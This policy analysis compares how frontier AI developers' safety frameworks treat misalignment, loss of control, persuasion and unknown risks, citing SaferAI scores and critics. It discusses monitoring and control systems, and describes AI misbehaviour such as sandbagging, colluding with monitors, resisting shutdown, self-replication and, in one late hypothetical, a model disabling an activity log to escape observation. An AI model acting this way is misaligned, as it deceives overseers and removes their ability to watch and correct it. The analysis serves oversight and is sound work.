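When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 3.0 of its framework, it said it had expanded the framework to cover models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct, modify or shut them down. But the framework's wording was in some ways weaker than before. In February Google DeepMind had called monitoring "an effective mitigation" at Level 1, but by September it had changed this to "one possible mitigation". It also labelled the section illustrative and set no criteria for deciding when the risk of misalignment was acceptable.

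The same version made a more important change outside the misalignment section by strengthening the rules for automated AI research. Google DeepMind moved this domain out of the misuse category and acknowledged that a model able to automate AI research might also be better at undermining human control. It now required a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before large-scale internal use as well as before external release.

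Version 3.1 combines the two subjects in one domain. A single "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level replaces the two reasoning levels, and its definition repeats the old Level 1 almost word for word. The main difference is in what Google DeepMind promises to do once a model reaches the level. It will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may take account of the model's tendencies, its abilities and the defences around it. An internal governance body must find the risk acceptable before external release or high-risk internal use, such as automating AI research or building the company's security systems. If internal use would be too risky without a safeguard such as chain-of-thought monitoring, Google DeepMind will apply one.

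This is an improvement, because misalignment now has a threshold that leads to a decision. But Google DeepMind calls the new threshold a Tracked Capability Level, a type it reserves for harm that is "significant but not severe". It is hard to see why a model that might significantly undermine human control belongs there. The label matters because a model at a tracked level needs a risk assessment but no safety case.

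The old Level 2 has no direct successor either. The next thresholds in the joint domain are for accelerating or automating AI research, and a model that reaches one of them needs a safety case. But a model might learn to evade its monitors without speeding up research much, and version 3.1 has no threshold for that ability.

Google DeepMind can also approve a model if it judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Evidence about a model's tendencies is useful, but it is the kind a deceptive model could most easily distort. The approval applies only to deployment, and further development is explicitly exempt. It is unclear whether an internal hacking test like OpenAI's would need approval.

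### OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

OpenAI divided its old category of model autonomy in April 2025. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, and the parts closest to misalignment became Research Categories. OpenAI listed a potential response for each:

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction | A report on safeguards against misalignment, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
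| Sandbagging | Perform differently on tests than in real use | Better testing, or a cautious upper limit |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources | Turn it into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with monitoring models or plant flaws in safety code | Safeguards that withstand this behaviour, if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |

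Two of the responses depend on how the model is rated for a different risk. If a model tried to sabotage its safeguards but was rated below High for weapons, hacking and self-improvement, the response would not apply. OpenAI can argue that such a model is not capable enough to do severe harm. But that argument relies on accurate tests for the other categories, and a model willing to undermine safeguards might also be willing to undermine tests.

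OpenAI's two tables don't quite match. The Research Categories table calls for a misalignment report when a model is High in any Tracked Category, but the Tracked Categories table lists safeguards against misalignment only for cybersecurity, and only for large-scale internal use. A model that is High for biology would therefore seem to need the report, though no safeguards against misalignment are listed for it.

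OpenAI also describes the kinds of argument such a report could include. One is that the model cannot carry out harmful tasks by itself. Others are that it applies human values in unfamiliar situations, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule out severe harm. The last two are that oversight would catch the model if it tried to cause harm, or that the system's design leaves it no means of doing so. These two do not require the model to be trustworthy, so they are more useful when nobody is sure whether it is.

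Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's new framework was "much better" on misalignment during internal use, but still found the proposed safeguards inadequate. OpenAI had also said almost nothing about how sure it needed to be that they worked. The subtitle of the same post on AI Lab Watch calls the document "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

OpenAI gives loss of control a more formal place in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document it keeps for regulators. The table of contents lists risk tiers for loss of control, cyber offence, CBRN and harmful manipulation, the same four risks that the EU's code of practice makes mandatory. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still treats as the foundation, has no Tracked Category called "loss of control".

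Meta added loss-of-control outcomes to its framework in April 2026, and Anthropic has introduced a threshold for sabotage by its own models. Anthropic had promised in the earlier version 2.2 of its framework to develop "an affirmative case" for the safety of more capable models, but Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of how it would do so.

### Whether the additions amount to coverage

SaferAI's scores are the best available comparison of what companies had promised to do about misaligned models, rather than whether they named the risk. The relevant criterion, "assurance processes", covers ways of producing positive evidence that a model is safe when security and misuse safeguards are not enough. The median score was 6%, the lowest for any type of safeguard. OpenAI scored highest at 30%, the other companies scored between 0% and 22%, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or below. By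 comparison, the best score was 74% for security and 40% for safeguards against misuse.

The criterion has three parts, and no company scored above 50% on any of them:

- **Plans.** OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each got 25% for intending to develop assurance processes. None of them made clear whether the processes had to be ready before a model became dangerous.
- **Evidence.** OpenAI got 50% for its list of possible arguments about a misaligned model, though Stelling and colleagues objected that these describe good behaviour and give no measurable standard. The other eleven companies got 10% or less.
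- **Assumptions.** Google DeepMind got 50% for recognising that its methods depend on assumptions, for instance about a model's tendencies. It did not spell out which assumptions each method needs.

Some frameworks also did not define how much risk from misalignment or loss of control was acceptable. xAI's framework gave a figure for acceptable risk from catastrophic misuse but no equivalent for loss of control. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had no acceptance criteria for misalignment.

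These scores predate version 3.1, which would probably raise Google DeepMind's score for its acceptance process. Its assurance score might rise less, because version 3.1 lists measures such as restricting a model's access, monitoring it and training it to be aligned, but sets no standard for how well they must work.

A score of 6% reflects how hard these risks are to address as well as any neglect. Stelling and colleagues accept that effective safeguards against loss of control are still an open research problem, so no company could copy them from a rival. But a company could write some of the missing text without a scientific advance, including which internal uses it would suspend, who could order the suspension and what evidence it would need to lift it.

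In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident and the first signs that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI announced that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs.

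OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It had focused on internal use and the training runs it considered riskiest, leaving some training with tools unmonitored. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it required monitoring of every use with tools.

The new system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It estimates that the system uses about a fifth as much computing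 power as the work it monitors.

Much of this applies during training and testing, whereas the framework's explicit safeguards against misalignment applied to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI therefore did more than its High-level rules required, which counts in its favour and is a reason not to judge it by the document alone. But the new measures rested on a company statement, which OpenAI could revise more easily than a framework. OpenAI said it would add them to the Preparedness Framework.

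Putting them in the framework would not show that they work, either. Outsiders can judge whether they work only by examining a company's evidence about particular models, as METR has begun to do in its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

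## The reasons developers give for including or excluding risks

Google DeepMind and OpenAI explained why they postponed addressing misalignment, but most companies give no reason for the risks they leave out. Readers therefore can't tell whether a company studied a danger and set it aside or never considered it. A panelist for the Future of Life Institute made a similar complaint about the companies' tests. When a company does give reasons, they may serve its own interests better than the public's.

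### Which companies explain their exclusions

Stelling and colleagues have a separate criterion for explanations, numbered 1.1.2. A company that leaves out any of the main risks needs a strong reason for each omission, backed by the scientific literature, its own threat models (if it is open about them), or the judgement of named outside experts. It earns further credit for listing risks it might add later and the exact conditions for adding them.

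A score above 50% for explanations can also make up for gaps in coverage, so a company that tracked two domains and defended the choice well could score highly on both criteria. No company has scored above 50%, and OpenAI has the highest mark, at exactly 50%.

Only two other companies, Anthropic and G42, score above 10%, with 25% each. Cohere, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA score 10%. Amazon, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and xAI score 0%. Amazon, for example, lists its three domains without saying why it leaves out manipulation and loss of control.

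Anthropic earned its credit for two short passages in version 2.2 of its policy. In a footnote, it acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but wrote that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include. On cyber operations, which it tested for without setting a threshold, it suggested that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary, for instance because defenders could use the same abilities. Stelling and colleagues reply that a poorly understood risk calls for better risk modelling rather than dismissal. They also found no reason given for omitting loss of control. Anthropic had based its priorities on commissioned research, domain experts and forecasters, and the reviewers think the subject would have come up in these sources.

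G42 said it started with biological risks, cybersecurity and autonomous operations in specialised fields, then narrowed these down by their potential impact and how feasible they were to measure and monitor. It named autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as domains it might add, and said it would consider near misses, expert advice and changes in industry standards when deciding. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* seems to have counted these two candidates as covered, which would explain why it disagrees with METR about G42.) G42 lost marks because it did not explain why it left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons or automated AI research.

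G42's mark deserves some caution. Stelling and colleagues call it "commendable" that G42 named METR and SaferAI as the outside organisations that helped it refine the list. SaferAI discloses its role, but it is badly placed to judge whether its own advice was a good reason for an exclusion.

The scores for OpenAI and Meta are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI scored 50% and Meta 10%, although the reviewers praise both companies for publishing the conditions a risk must meet and fault both for not showing why the excluded risks don't meet those conditions. OpenAI's Research Categories, which amount to a list of risks it might track later, probably account for much of the difference. The criticism is a little harsh on OpenAI, which did explain why it moved nuclear weapons and autonomy out of the tracked group, though its explanation for persuasion is much weaker.

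### Cohere's refusal

Cohere makes one of the most explicit arguments for leaving risks out. It prefers to concentrate on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today", and declines to follow the usual approach of setting thresholds for catastrophic dangers such as radiological and nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication. It argues that studies of these more extreme dangers often lack clear threat models or developed methods. In its view, researchers studying biological weapons focus on access to information and neglect the other steps that lead to an attack. It adds that they have not systematically compared language models with other sources of information, such as the internet.

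Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere's reasons for excluding these threats a score of 10%. Cohere cites none of the studies it criticises, and the reviewers hold that anyone who excludes a well-established risk needs strong evidence for doing so. They also found no indication of what would change Cohere's mind. Cohere calls for more work on assessing these threats but doesn't promise to do any of it.

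Cohere's explicit reasoning is still useful because outsiders can check its complaint about biology, whereas Amazon gives no reason for omitting manipulation that they could assess. Parts of Cohere's complaint are now out of date. Amazon's framework describes controlled trials that compare people who have a model with people who don't, and its threshold depends on what the model adds beyond internet search and other existing tools. G42 has proposed having volunteers do realistic but safe laboratory work with and without a model's help. These are close to the comparisons Cohere said were missing. Its complaint may have been a fair criticism of the early research, but it is a poor reason to leave biology out indefinitely.

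The phrase "observable today" is a bigger problem because nobody can observe a catastrophe that hasn't happened. A company that applied this condition strictly would exclude nearly all the risks a frontier framework is meant to cover. OpenAI, by contrast, accepts in a footnote that a new risk may need significant safeguards even though the harm has never occurred.

Cohere could make a better argument based on its actual circumstances. It rates harms in the business settings where its customers use its models, and it accepts that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. A company that sells only to identified businesses could reasonably say that its customers are unlikely to build weapons, though it would still have to address stolen models and customers who put the model into public products.

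### The tests OpenAI and Meta apply

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates passes all five of the following tests.

| Test | What OpenAI requires | What the test tends to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Vague or unforeseen dangers |
| Measurable | Tests, which OpenAI can build or adopt, that closely track the potential for the harm | Dangers that are hard to study, such as nuclear weapons work |
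| Severe | A plausible threat model that ends in thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses | Discrimination, most fraud and harm to individual users |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker by using the tools of about 2021 | Harms that people could already cause just as easily |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that nobody has a feasible way to put right | Gradual harms that society can correct |

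OpenAI credits Meta's framework as a partial source for these tests. The version of Meta's framework that SaferAI scored had four tests, which required an outcome to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It had no separate test of measurability, yet its list of domains was no longer than OpenAI's. So removing the measurability test would not necessarily make a framework broader, because the other tests already exclude many risks.

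OpenAI names its criteria when explaining only one of the domains it reclassified. It separated AI self-improvement from the old autonomy category because, it says, a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities would be plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. Its reasons for demoting nuclear weapons are mostly practical. The necessary expertise is classified, fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and OpenAI says nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. On these grounds, the risk mainly fails the measurability criterion, with some doubt about its plausibility. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building nuclear weapons, and tests whether they do.

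Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviewed the new framework in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, accepted the change for nuclear and radiological weapons because he thought that biology was by far the largest of the four weapons threats and that prioritising is important. He objected much more strongly to the demotion of autonomous replication. OpenAI had called the threat models for autonomy immature, but in the same week researchers had reported results from RepliBench, a new benchmark for autonomous replication. Mowshowitz took the results to show that models were close to replicating autonomously. The results didn't refute OpenAI, since a benchmark doesn't supply a complete threat model, but they made it harder to argue that the subject was too undeveloped for any threshold.

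OpenAI also seems to apply the measurability test more loosely to some domains than to others. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable assistant, and it is not obvious how anyone would measure that before the researchers had used the model for a while. Mowshowitz found it odd that OpenAI had not expressed the threshold as a percentage increase in the speed of work. If a rough description is good enough for self-improvement, OpenAI could also write one for autonomous replication or persuasion.

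### Persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, in 2023, included persuasion as a full category alongside cybersecurity, CBRN and model autonomy. A model would reach the Critical level if it could create content that would convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their natural interest. Mowshowitz paraphrased the level below, High, as roughly the skill of someone who could change a whole country. At the time, OpenAI's policy was not to release a model that still posed more than a medium risk.

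In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion as a risk category from its Preparedness Framework and did not make it a Research Category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the policies that would deal with it instead. These include the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI also says that many of the problems need solutions from society as a whole, and mentions its support for technical standards and state laws on labelling the origin of digital content.

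OpenAI states that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", without saying which criterion they fail. The sentence refers to the definition of severe harm, which suggests they fail the severity criterion. Mowshowitz thought the only technical explanation was that they fail the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Because OpenAI's reason is unclear, checking persuasion against all five criteria is worthwhile.

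Manipulation passes the plausibility test fairly easily, at least for lesser harms, because OpenAI investigates people who use its products for influence operations. The evidence on measurability is mixed. Google DeepMind has measured how much Gemini changes study participants' beliefs, and OpenAI has since listed risk tiers for manipulation in the document it keeps for regulators. But OpenAI's test requires a measurement that closely tracks the potential for severe harm, and a change of opinion in a study is only weak evidence that a real campaign could lead to thousands of deaths.

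Severity and novelty both depend on how persuasive the model is. Today's political spam falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests would surely meet it. OpenAI's definition of novelty takes account of scale, cost and who is responsible, so a small group that could hold a separate, tailored conversation with each of several million voters would be doing something new, even though propaganda is ancient.

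The last test is the most contested. Voters can remove a government at the next election, and people who believe a false story can learn that it was false. Mowshowitz concedes that there is good reason to leave out a harm if society can deal with it after it starts. But he objects that strong persuasion could prevent the remedy, because the people who would have to act might no longer want to. A model at the Critical level could presumably convince its own testers that it was well below it.

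Persuasion in its present form therefore fails at least one test, but at the 2023 Critical level it might pass all of them except measurability. OpenAI judges its other domains by what models may be able to do in the future. It tracked biology and cybersecurity even though it said, when it published the framework, that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in such areas. By the same reasoning, persuasion should at least have become a Research Category, which requires only the potential to cause or contribute to severe harm.

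The other policies don't fully replace what OpenAI removed. A ban on political campaigning restricts how customers use a released model, while a capability threshold applies before release, regardless of who the customers are or whether anyone has broken a rule. Labels that show where a video came from are useful against forgeries but do little about a persuasive conversation. Mowshowitz accepts that society and other OpenAI teams should handle much of the lower-level risk, but he doubts that any society-wide response could cope with a Critical model, even with warning.

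Goldman and Kahn's Fortune report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), found experts divided. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution and elsewhere, called the framework an example of the technology sector's "hubris". She argued that persuasion could be existentially dangerous for children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states. Harm to individual children would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe, so Radsch is partly disputing that definition. Oren Etzioni, the founder of an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, thought the decision was a mistake because language models are becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue.

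An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI defended the change. The researcher thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle disinformation, and that persuasion was both difficult to test before release and more ambiguous than weapons or hacking. Research from Cornell and MIT, which Goldman and Kahn mention, supports the point about ambiguity. In that research, conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The same ability can correct a false belief or create one, so a test of persuasive power alone would not distinguish the two. But OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, which is ambiguous in much the same way because the ability to find flaws also helps defenders.

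### The charge of convenience

Etzioni's remark about revenue is one form of a broader accusation that developers favour selection tests that happen to spare them work. The bluntest wording came from OpenAI's own o3 model. When Mowshowitz asked it about the framework, its output described the requirement for instantaneous or irremediable harm as looking "engineered rather than principled". Mowshowitz thought this partly unfair, for the reason given above. The accusation is more serious for two of the other tests.

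A company that tracks only what it can measure has less reason to build a test for a risk it would prefer not to track. OpenAI's definition partly guards against this by referring to evaluations that OpenAI "can construct or adopt", not just those it already has. But OpenAI also judges what it can construct. Its announcement describes the Tracked Categories as areas where it has "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", which is uncomfortably close to tracking the risks it was already equipped to handle. OpenAI promises to develop tests for the Research Categories and review them periodically, but sets no deadline for any of the tests. For persuasion, the framework contains no such promise, only a statement that OpenAI continues to study the subject.

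Critics also object to any rule that measures a model's danger against what already exists. They worry that each reckless release by a rival makes the next model look less dangerous by comparison, and so reduces what every other company has to do. How far this is true depends on how the rule is worded.

A rival's release is fairly unlikely to remove a risk from coverage under OpenAI's net-new test, because the test compares an outcome with what people could do with the tools of about 2021 and without frontier AI. If a rival released a model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, biological weapons would still count as net new for OpenAI. Meta's rule is more vulnerable to rivals' releases. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with a clear commitment to stop development if its safeguards fail, but note that the rule covers models that would "uniquely enable" one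 of its threat scenarios. If a rival's model already enabled the same scenario, Meta could argue that its own did not do so uniquely.

OpenAI has a different clause that does respond to rivals, though it affects the level of safeguards, not the list of risks. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that domain. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic's version 2.2 had a similar provision, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

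Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up", and the AI critic Gary Marcus also saw OpenAI's clause as a sign of such a race. Mowshowitz was more sympathetic, and thought the clause created good incentives if everyone could agree on what counted as dangerous. He especially liked the duty to announce the change. But he worried that two companies might each claim the other was the reckless one, and suggested that a trusted third party check.

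If two companies both had OpenAI's clause and judged each other's safeguards accurately, neither could let its own fall below the other's, so they could not drive each other down to weaker ones. The danger comes from companies that misjudge their rivals' safeguards, or from a third company that has no such limit. Stelling and colleagues object more generally that a company should decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and that a rival's behaviour should not change the amount.

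### The case for a filter

The best defence of the selection tests is that no company can prepare for every risk. OpenAI's deeper evaluations can include laboratory studies and assessments by outside specialists, which take time and scarce expertise. Adding risks with a weak case for inclusion leaves less of both for work on biological weapons and cyber attacks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

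A threshold that cannot be measured may also fail to protect anyone. Suppose OpenAI had kept its 2023 Critical level for persuasion, the ability to convince almost anyone of anything, but could not test whether a model had reached it. Before each release, OpenAI could truthfully report that it had no evidence of a breach. Outsiders could not show otherwise, so the framework would look broader without restricting OpenAI.

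Some outside analysts also accept measurability as a consideration. G42 used it to narrow its list of risks, with help from METR and SaferAI, two of the organisations that judge these frameworks. SaferAI did not fault G42 for this, but asked for more detail on how hard to measure a risk had to be before G42 would exclude it.

These are good arguments for treating risks differently, but weaker ones for leaving a risk out. Mowshowitz suggests that a company define High and Critical levels even for abilities it cannot yet measure, judge them qualitatively for now, and treat a model as High if there is good reason to suspect that it is. OpenAI already does something like this for sandbagging, where it may assume a cautious upper limit. It also describes its threshold decisions in general as a "holistic judgment" of all the available evidence. Such a threshold can constrain a company, provided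 that uncertainty counts against release. The company would then sometimes hold back a harmless model, and neither Mowshowitz nor SaferAI has estimated how often.

### Telling priorities from convenience

A company's motives for dropping a risk are hard to see from outside, but the most useful evidence would be a record of how close its models were to the threshold at the time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were "inching up" on it. OpenAI's removal of persuasion would look like an attempt to avoid a duty it was about to face if its internal results had been climbing towards the High threshold in early 2025, but like ordinary prioritising if they had been low and stable.

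The critics did not cite results of either kind. OpenAI published the new framework just before it released o3, which invites suspicion but does not show that o3 was close to High for persuasion. Mowshowitz's own estimate for an earlier model, GPT-4 Turbo, slightly favours OpenAI. He gave it 1.5 for persuasion (where 1 was Low and 4 was Critical), the lowest of his scores for the five categories in the first framework. However, models had improved a great deal by the time OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework.

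The risks a company includes are also evidence of its motives. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement, which is close to the centre of its business, and a developer that cared only about convenience would be unlikely to do that. But this requires little of OpenAI at first, because the High level calls only for tighter security, and Mowshowitz thinks a company building such models should have most of those controls anyway. Cybersecurity, which passed the five tests, is better evidence in OpenAI's favour because its Critical threshold led to restrictions on Astra and paused some of the company's work.

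OpenAI could settle part of the argument by publishing its answer to each of the five tests for every risk it considered, including the ones it rejected. Outside experts could then apply the same tests without seeing OpenAI's answers. The charge that OpenAI excluded persuasion for convenience would be much weaker if most of them excluded it too, and somewhat stronger if they disagreed with OpenAI mainly about risks that would be burdensome to track.

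Analysts can also check these explanations, more slowly, by watching what OpenAI does with its Research Categories. If OpenAI starts to track a category soon after a usable test appears, the difficulty of measuring it was probably a real obstacle. If a category stays under research for years while outsiders measure the ability and publish their results, the critics' explanation becomes the more likely one.

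## The demand to search for unknown risks

OpenAI and Meta can apply their published selection tests only to risks that somebody has already suggested. If nobody at a company has thought of a danger, the company will not set a threshold for it or look for it in a new model. SaferAI therefore wants developers to search regularly for kinds of harm that are not on their lists.

Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers need to search for unknown risks because they are pursuing abilities that no earlier system had, and the dangers of a new ability may differ from the ones people predicted. A company that doesn't search might learn of a danger only after it has hurt someone. A company that never looks beyond its own list of risks also has little basis for believing that the list is complete, though this doesn't prove that today's lists omit anything important.

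### New attacks and new kinds of harm

Most frontier developers already do some red teaming, but it usually starts from a harm the company knows about. For example, a tester might disguise a request for a nerve agent recipe as a scene from a novel. If the trick works, the company has found another way someone could use the model to cause that harm. In an open-ended search, the tester instead explores what the model can do and asks who might get hurt, without knowing in advance what a dangerous result would look like.

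OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for red teaming by human experts as part of the "deep dives" the company can order when less intensive tests leave doubt. This red teaming checks whether a model has crossed a threshold OpenAI has already written down, so Stelling and colleagues gave it no credit as a search for unknown risks. xAI mentions watching how people use its released models, but apparently only for "risks such as the kind contemplated herein", so an employee could notice a new kind of risk and have no instruction to report it.

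Some discoveries fall between a new attack and a new domain. SaferAI gives the example of a model with a longer context, which lets it take in more text at once. The model might use material the user supplies to learn a task that its developer never trained it for. A company that had called the model safe because it lacked specialist knowledge would then have to rework its threat model. SaferAI counts this kind of finding toward the demand, so a company could meet it without adding a domain to its framework.

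### What companies promise before release

SaferAI marks a company's own search and a search by outsiders separately, and gives the company's own search 70% of the weight. The checklist is the same for both:

- The company commits to a process, before release, that is dedicated to finding unknown risks.
- It states how much time, access and other resources the searchers get, and why that is enough.
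- It states what expertise the work requires, and why the searchers have it.

Few companies earn any credit for searching for unknown risks. Stelling and colleagues' discussion gives eight companies 0% and four 10%, but their results table gives nine 0%, Amazon 10%, and G42 and NVIDIA 7%. The discussion also names only these three as having earned any credit. In both versions, no company scored higher than the mark SaferAI gives for barely acknowledging a subject.

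Amazon got its 10% for describing a network of red teamers who are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Even that score may be too high, because Amazon uses "critical capability" for abilities within its three chosen domains, so its testers may be getting early warning of a listed danger rather than an unknown one. G42 suggests red teaming may reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks".

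Meta's 0% is the hardest of these marks to understand. If Meta expects a model to go well beyond the current frontier, it promises to hold a threat-modelling exercise in advance, to help determine whether the model "may pose novel risks". That promise seems to deserve at least partial credit, since the checklist requires only a dedicated process. Perhaps the researchers wanted people to test the model itself, since they also call this criterion "open-ended red teaming", whereas Meta describes workshops.

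The search for unknown risks makes up 5% of SaferAI's overall score, the same share as coverage of known risks. A company that went from 0% to full marks on this criterion would gain five percentage points overall, a large gain when the median overall score is only 18%.

### Looking again after release

A separate criterion covers whether, after releasing a model, a company keeps looking for new risks and uses what it finds to update its risk models. The table combines these marks with those for searching before release.

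| Company | Own search before release | Outside search before release | Finding new risks after release | Feeding them back into risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| G42 | 10% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| Amazon | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
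| NVIDIA | 10% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's results table gives Meta 75% and xAI 25% for finding new risks after release. The figures above instead follow the paper's discussion, which matches the detailed entry for Meta.

Meta promises periodic workshops, with outside experts where relevant, to identify new catastrophic outcomes or new ways that the outcomes it already lists could come about. If a workshop finds any, Meta will design tests for them. It also accepts that future additions "might be in entirely novel risk domains". Meta lost marks because it doesn't say how often the workshops happen, allows their format to vary and never explains why this method should find anything.

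Stelling and colleagues also object that Meta's process starts only when a model can carry out a whole threat scenario, by which time the model is already very dangerous. This is a little unfair, because Meta's periodic workshops don't depend on finding such a model. But the workshops have no schedule, so Meta could put them off for a long time without breaking its commitment.

Cohere scores the same as Meta on finding new risks, which is understandable because a company that prefers to track harms it can observe has good reason to keep observing. But it received no credit for explaining what it would do if it found a new risk.

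The Future of Life Institute also singled out Meta in its 2026 notes on companies' progress, for giving more detail on risk identification and threat modelling. The additions it praised at Google DeepMind, such as misalignment, are real improvements, but critics had been asking for some of them since 2024, so they are little evidence of whether Google DeepMind would notice a gap that nobody had pointed out. At Anthropic, the institute praised commitments to outside audits, which could check a company's search for unknown risks but not replace it.

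### OpenAI's former workstream

OpenAI once promised much of what SaferAI asks for. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) made "seeking out unknown-unknowns" one of five key elements, alongside testing for known risks and limiting the release of dangerous models. It admitted that its four risk categories were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep assessing whether it needed another and how to define its risk levels. It also promised to follow new research and monitor misuse of its models. Aleksander Madry, who led the company's preparedness work at the time, described the same process in a statement for US senators and said it was meant to detect new risks rapidly as they emerge.

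The framework also contained a good argument for keeping the main list short. OpenAI had chosen its four categories as the smallest set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. An unforeseen disaster might still require a model to be very good at hacking or persuasion, for example, and tests for those abilities would then give a warning. The list fails if the disaster instead requires an ability outside the four categories, and OpenAI could check its choice only against the scenarios it had imagined.

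OpenAI searched for unknown risks partly through a public contest. According to its *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the company asked people to identify unusual but plausible risk areas, received hundreds of entries in half a dozen languages, and awarded the ten best $25,000 each in credits for using its models. OpenAI says the contest helped it find new types of risk.

No previously unknown risk seems to have become a tracked domain. The three Tracked Categories in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which cover biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, all come from categories in the 2023 version. The first list may have been a good one, the search may have been too shallow, or the risks it found may have failed the five selection tests OpenAI introduced in 2025.

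Stelling and colleagues found no process for identifying unknown risks in the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, and say that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept its old process. The nearest replacement is the set of Research Categories, which OpenAI called "future-facing" and presented as a way to stay at the forefront of understanding emerging capabilities. OpenAI promises to review the latest findings on each category periodically, but it has already named all five, from sandbagging to nuclear and radiological weapons. It may add a capability if it determines that there is a real risk of severe harm, but it no longer explains how it would notice such a risk.

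### How a search could work

Developers could search for unknown risks with existing methods. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2022 study of red teaming by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, and a 2023 review by Koessler and Schuett of risk assessment techniques from other safety-critical industries. Campos and colleagues, who wrote the standard behind SaferAI's criteria, cite OpenAI's model card for GPT-4o as a foundation for exploring hazards in a structured way. The 2022 study used models far weaker than today's, so its findings are mainly of historical interest, but it shows that open-ended red teaming is older than the frameworks that leave it out.

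A company would first have to choose who will search for unknown risks. Biologists are likely to find biological dangers, so a team of experts in the domains its framework already covers may well produce the same list again. It would make sense to add people from fields outside those domains, such as banking, nursing or running power grids, and to have some of them work outside the company.

The searchers would need a version of the model that rarely refuses, like the one OpenAI aims to use in its capability tests, with the same tools customers will get. They would also need enough time to follow up on results that look odd but not obviously harmful.

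Some of the search would be free exploration, and some could follow a set method. Engineers use event trees, which start from one event and branch forward into its possible consequences, and fishbone diagrams, which start from a harm and work back to its causes. SaferAI recommends both for modelling risks. Event trees probably suit this search better, because the searchers can see what the model does but don't yet know what harms might follow.

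Suppose a tester gives a model a tedious office task and sees it switch off an activity log because the log was slowing it down. No harm results, but the model has worked out that escaping observation can help it reach a goal, which is an example of instrumental reasoning. SaferAI cites evidence of such reasoning as an example of a finding that should make a company revise several risk models at once. A model that can do this might, for instance, hide its tracks during a cyberattack or conceal flaws in safety research it was helping to write.

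The company would then work out how the behaviour could lead to severe harm, design a test for it and decide whether it belongs in an existing domain or needs a new one. Current frameworks are especially weak at this stage. Only NVIDIA's earned any marks for feeding red-teaming results into risk models.

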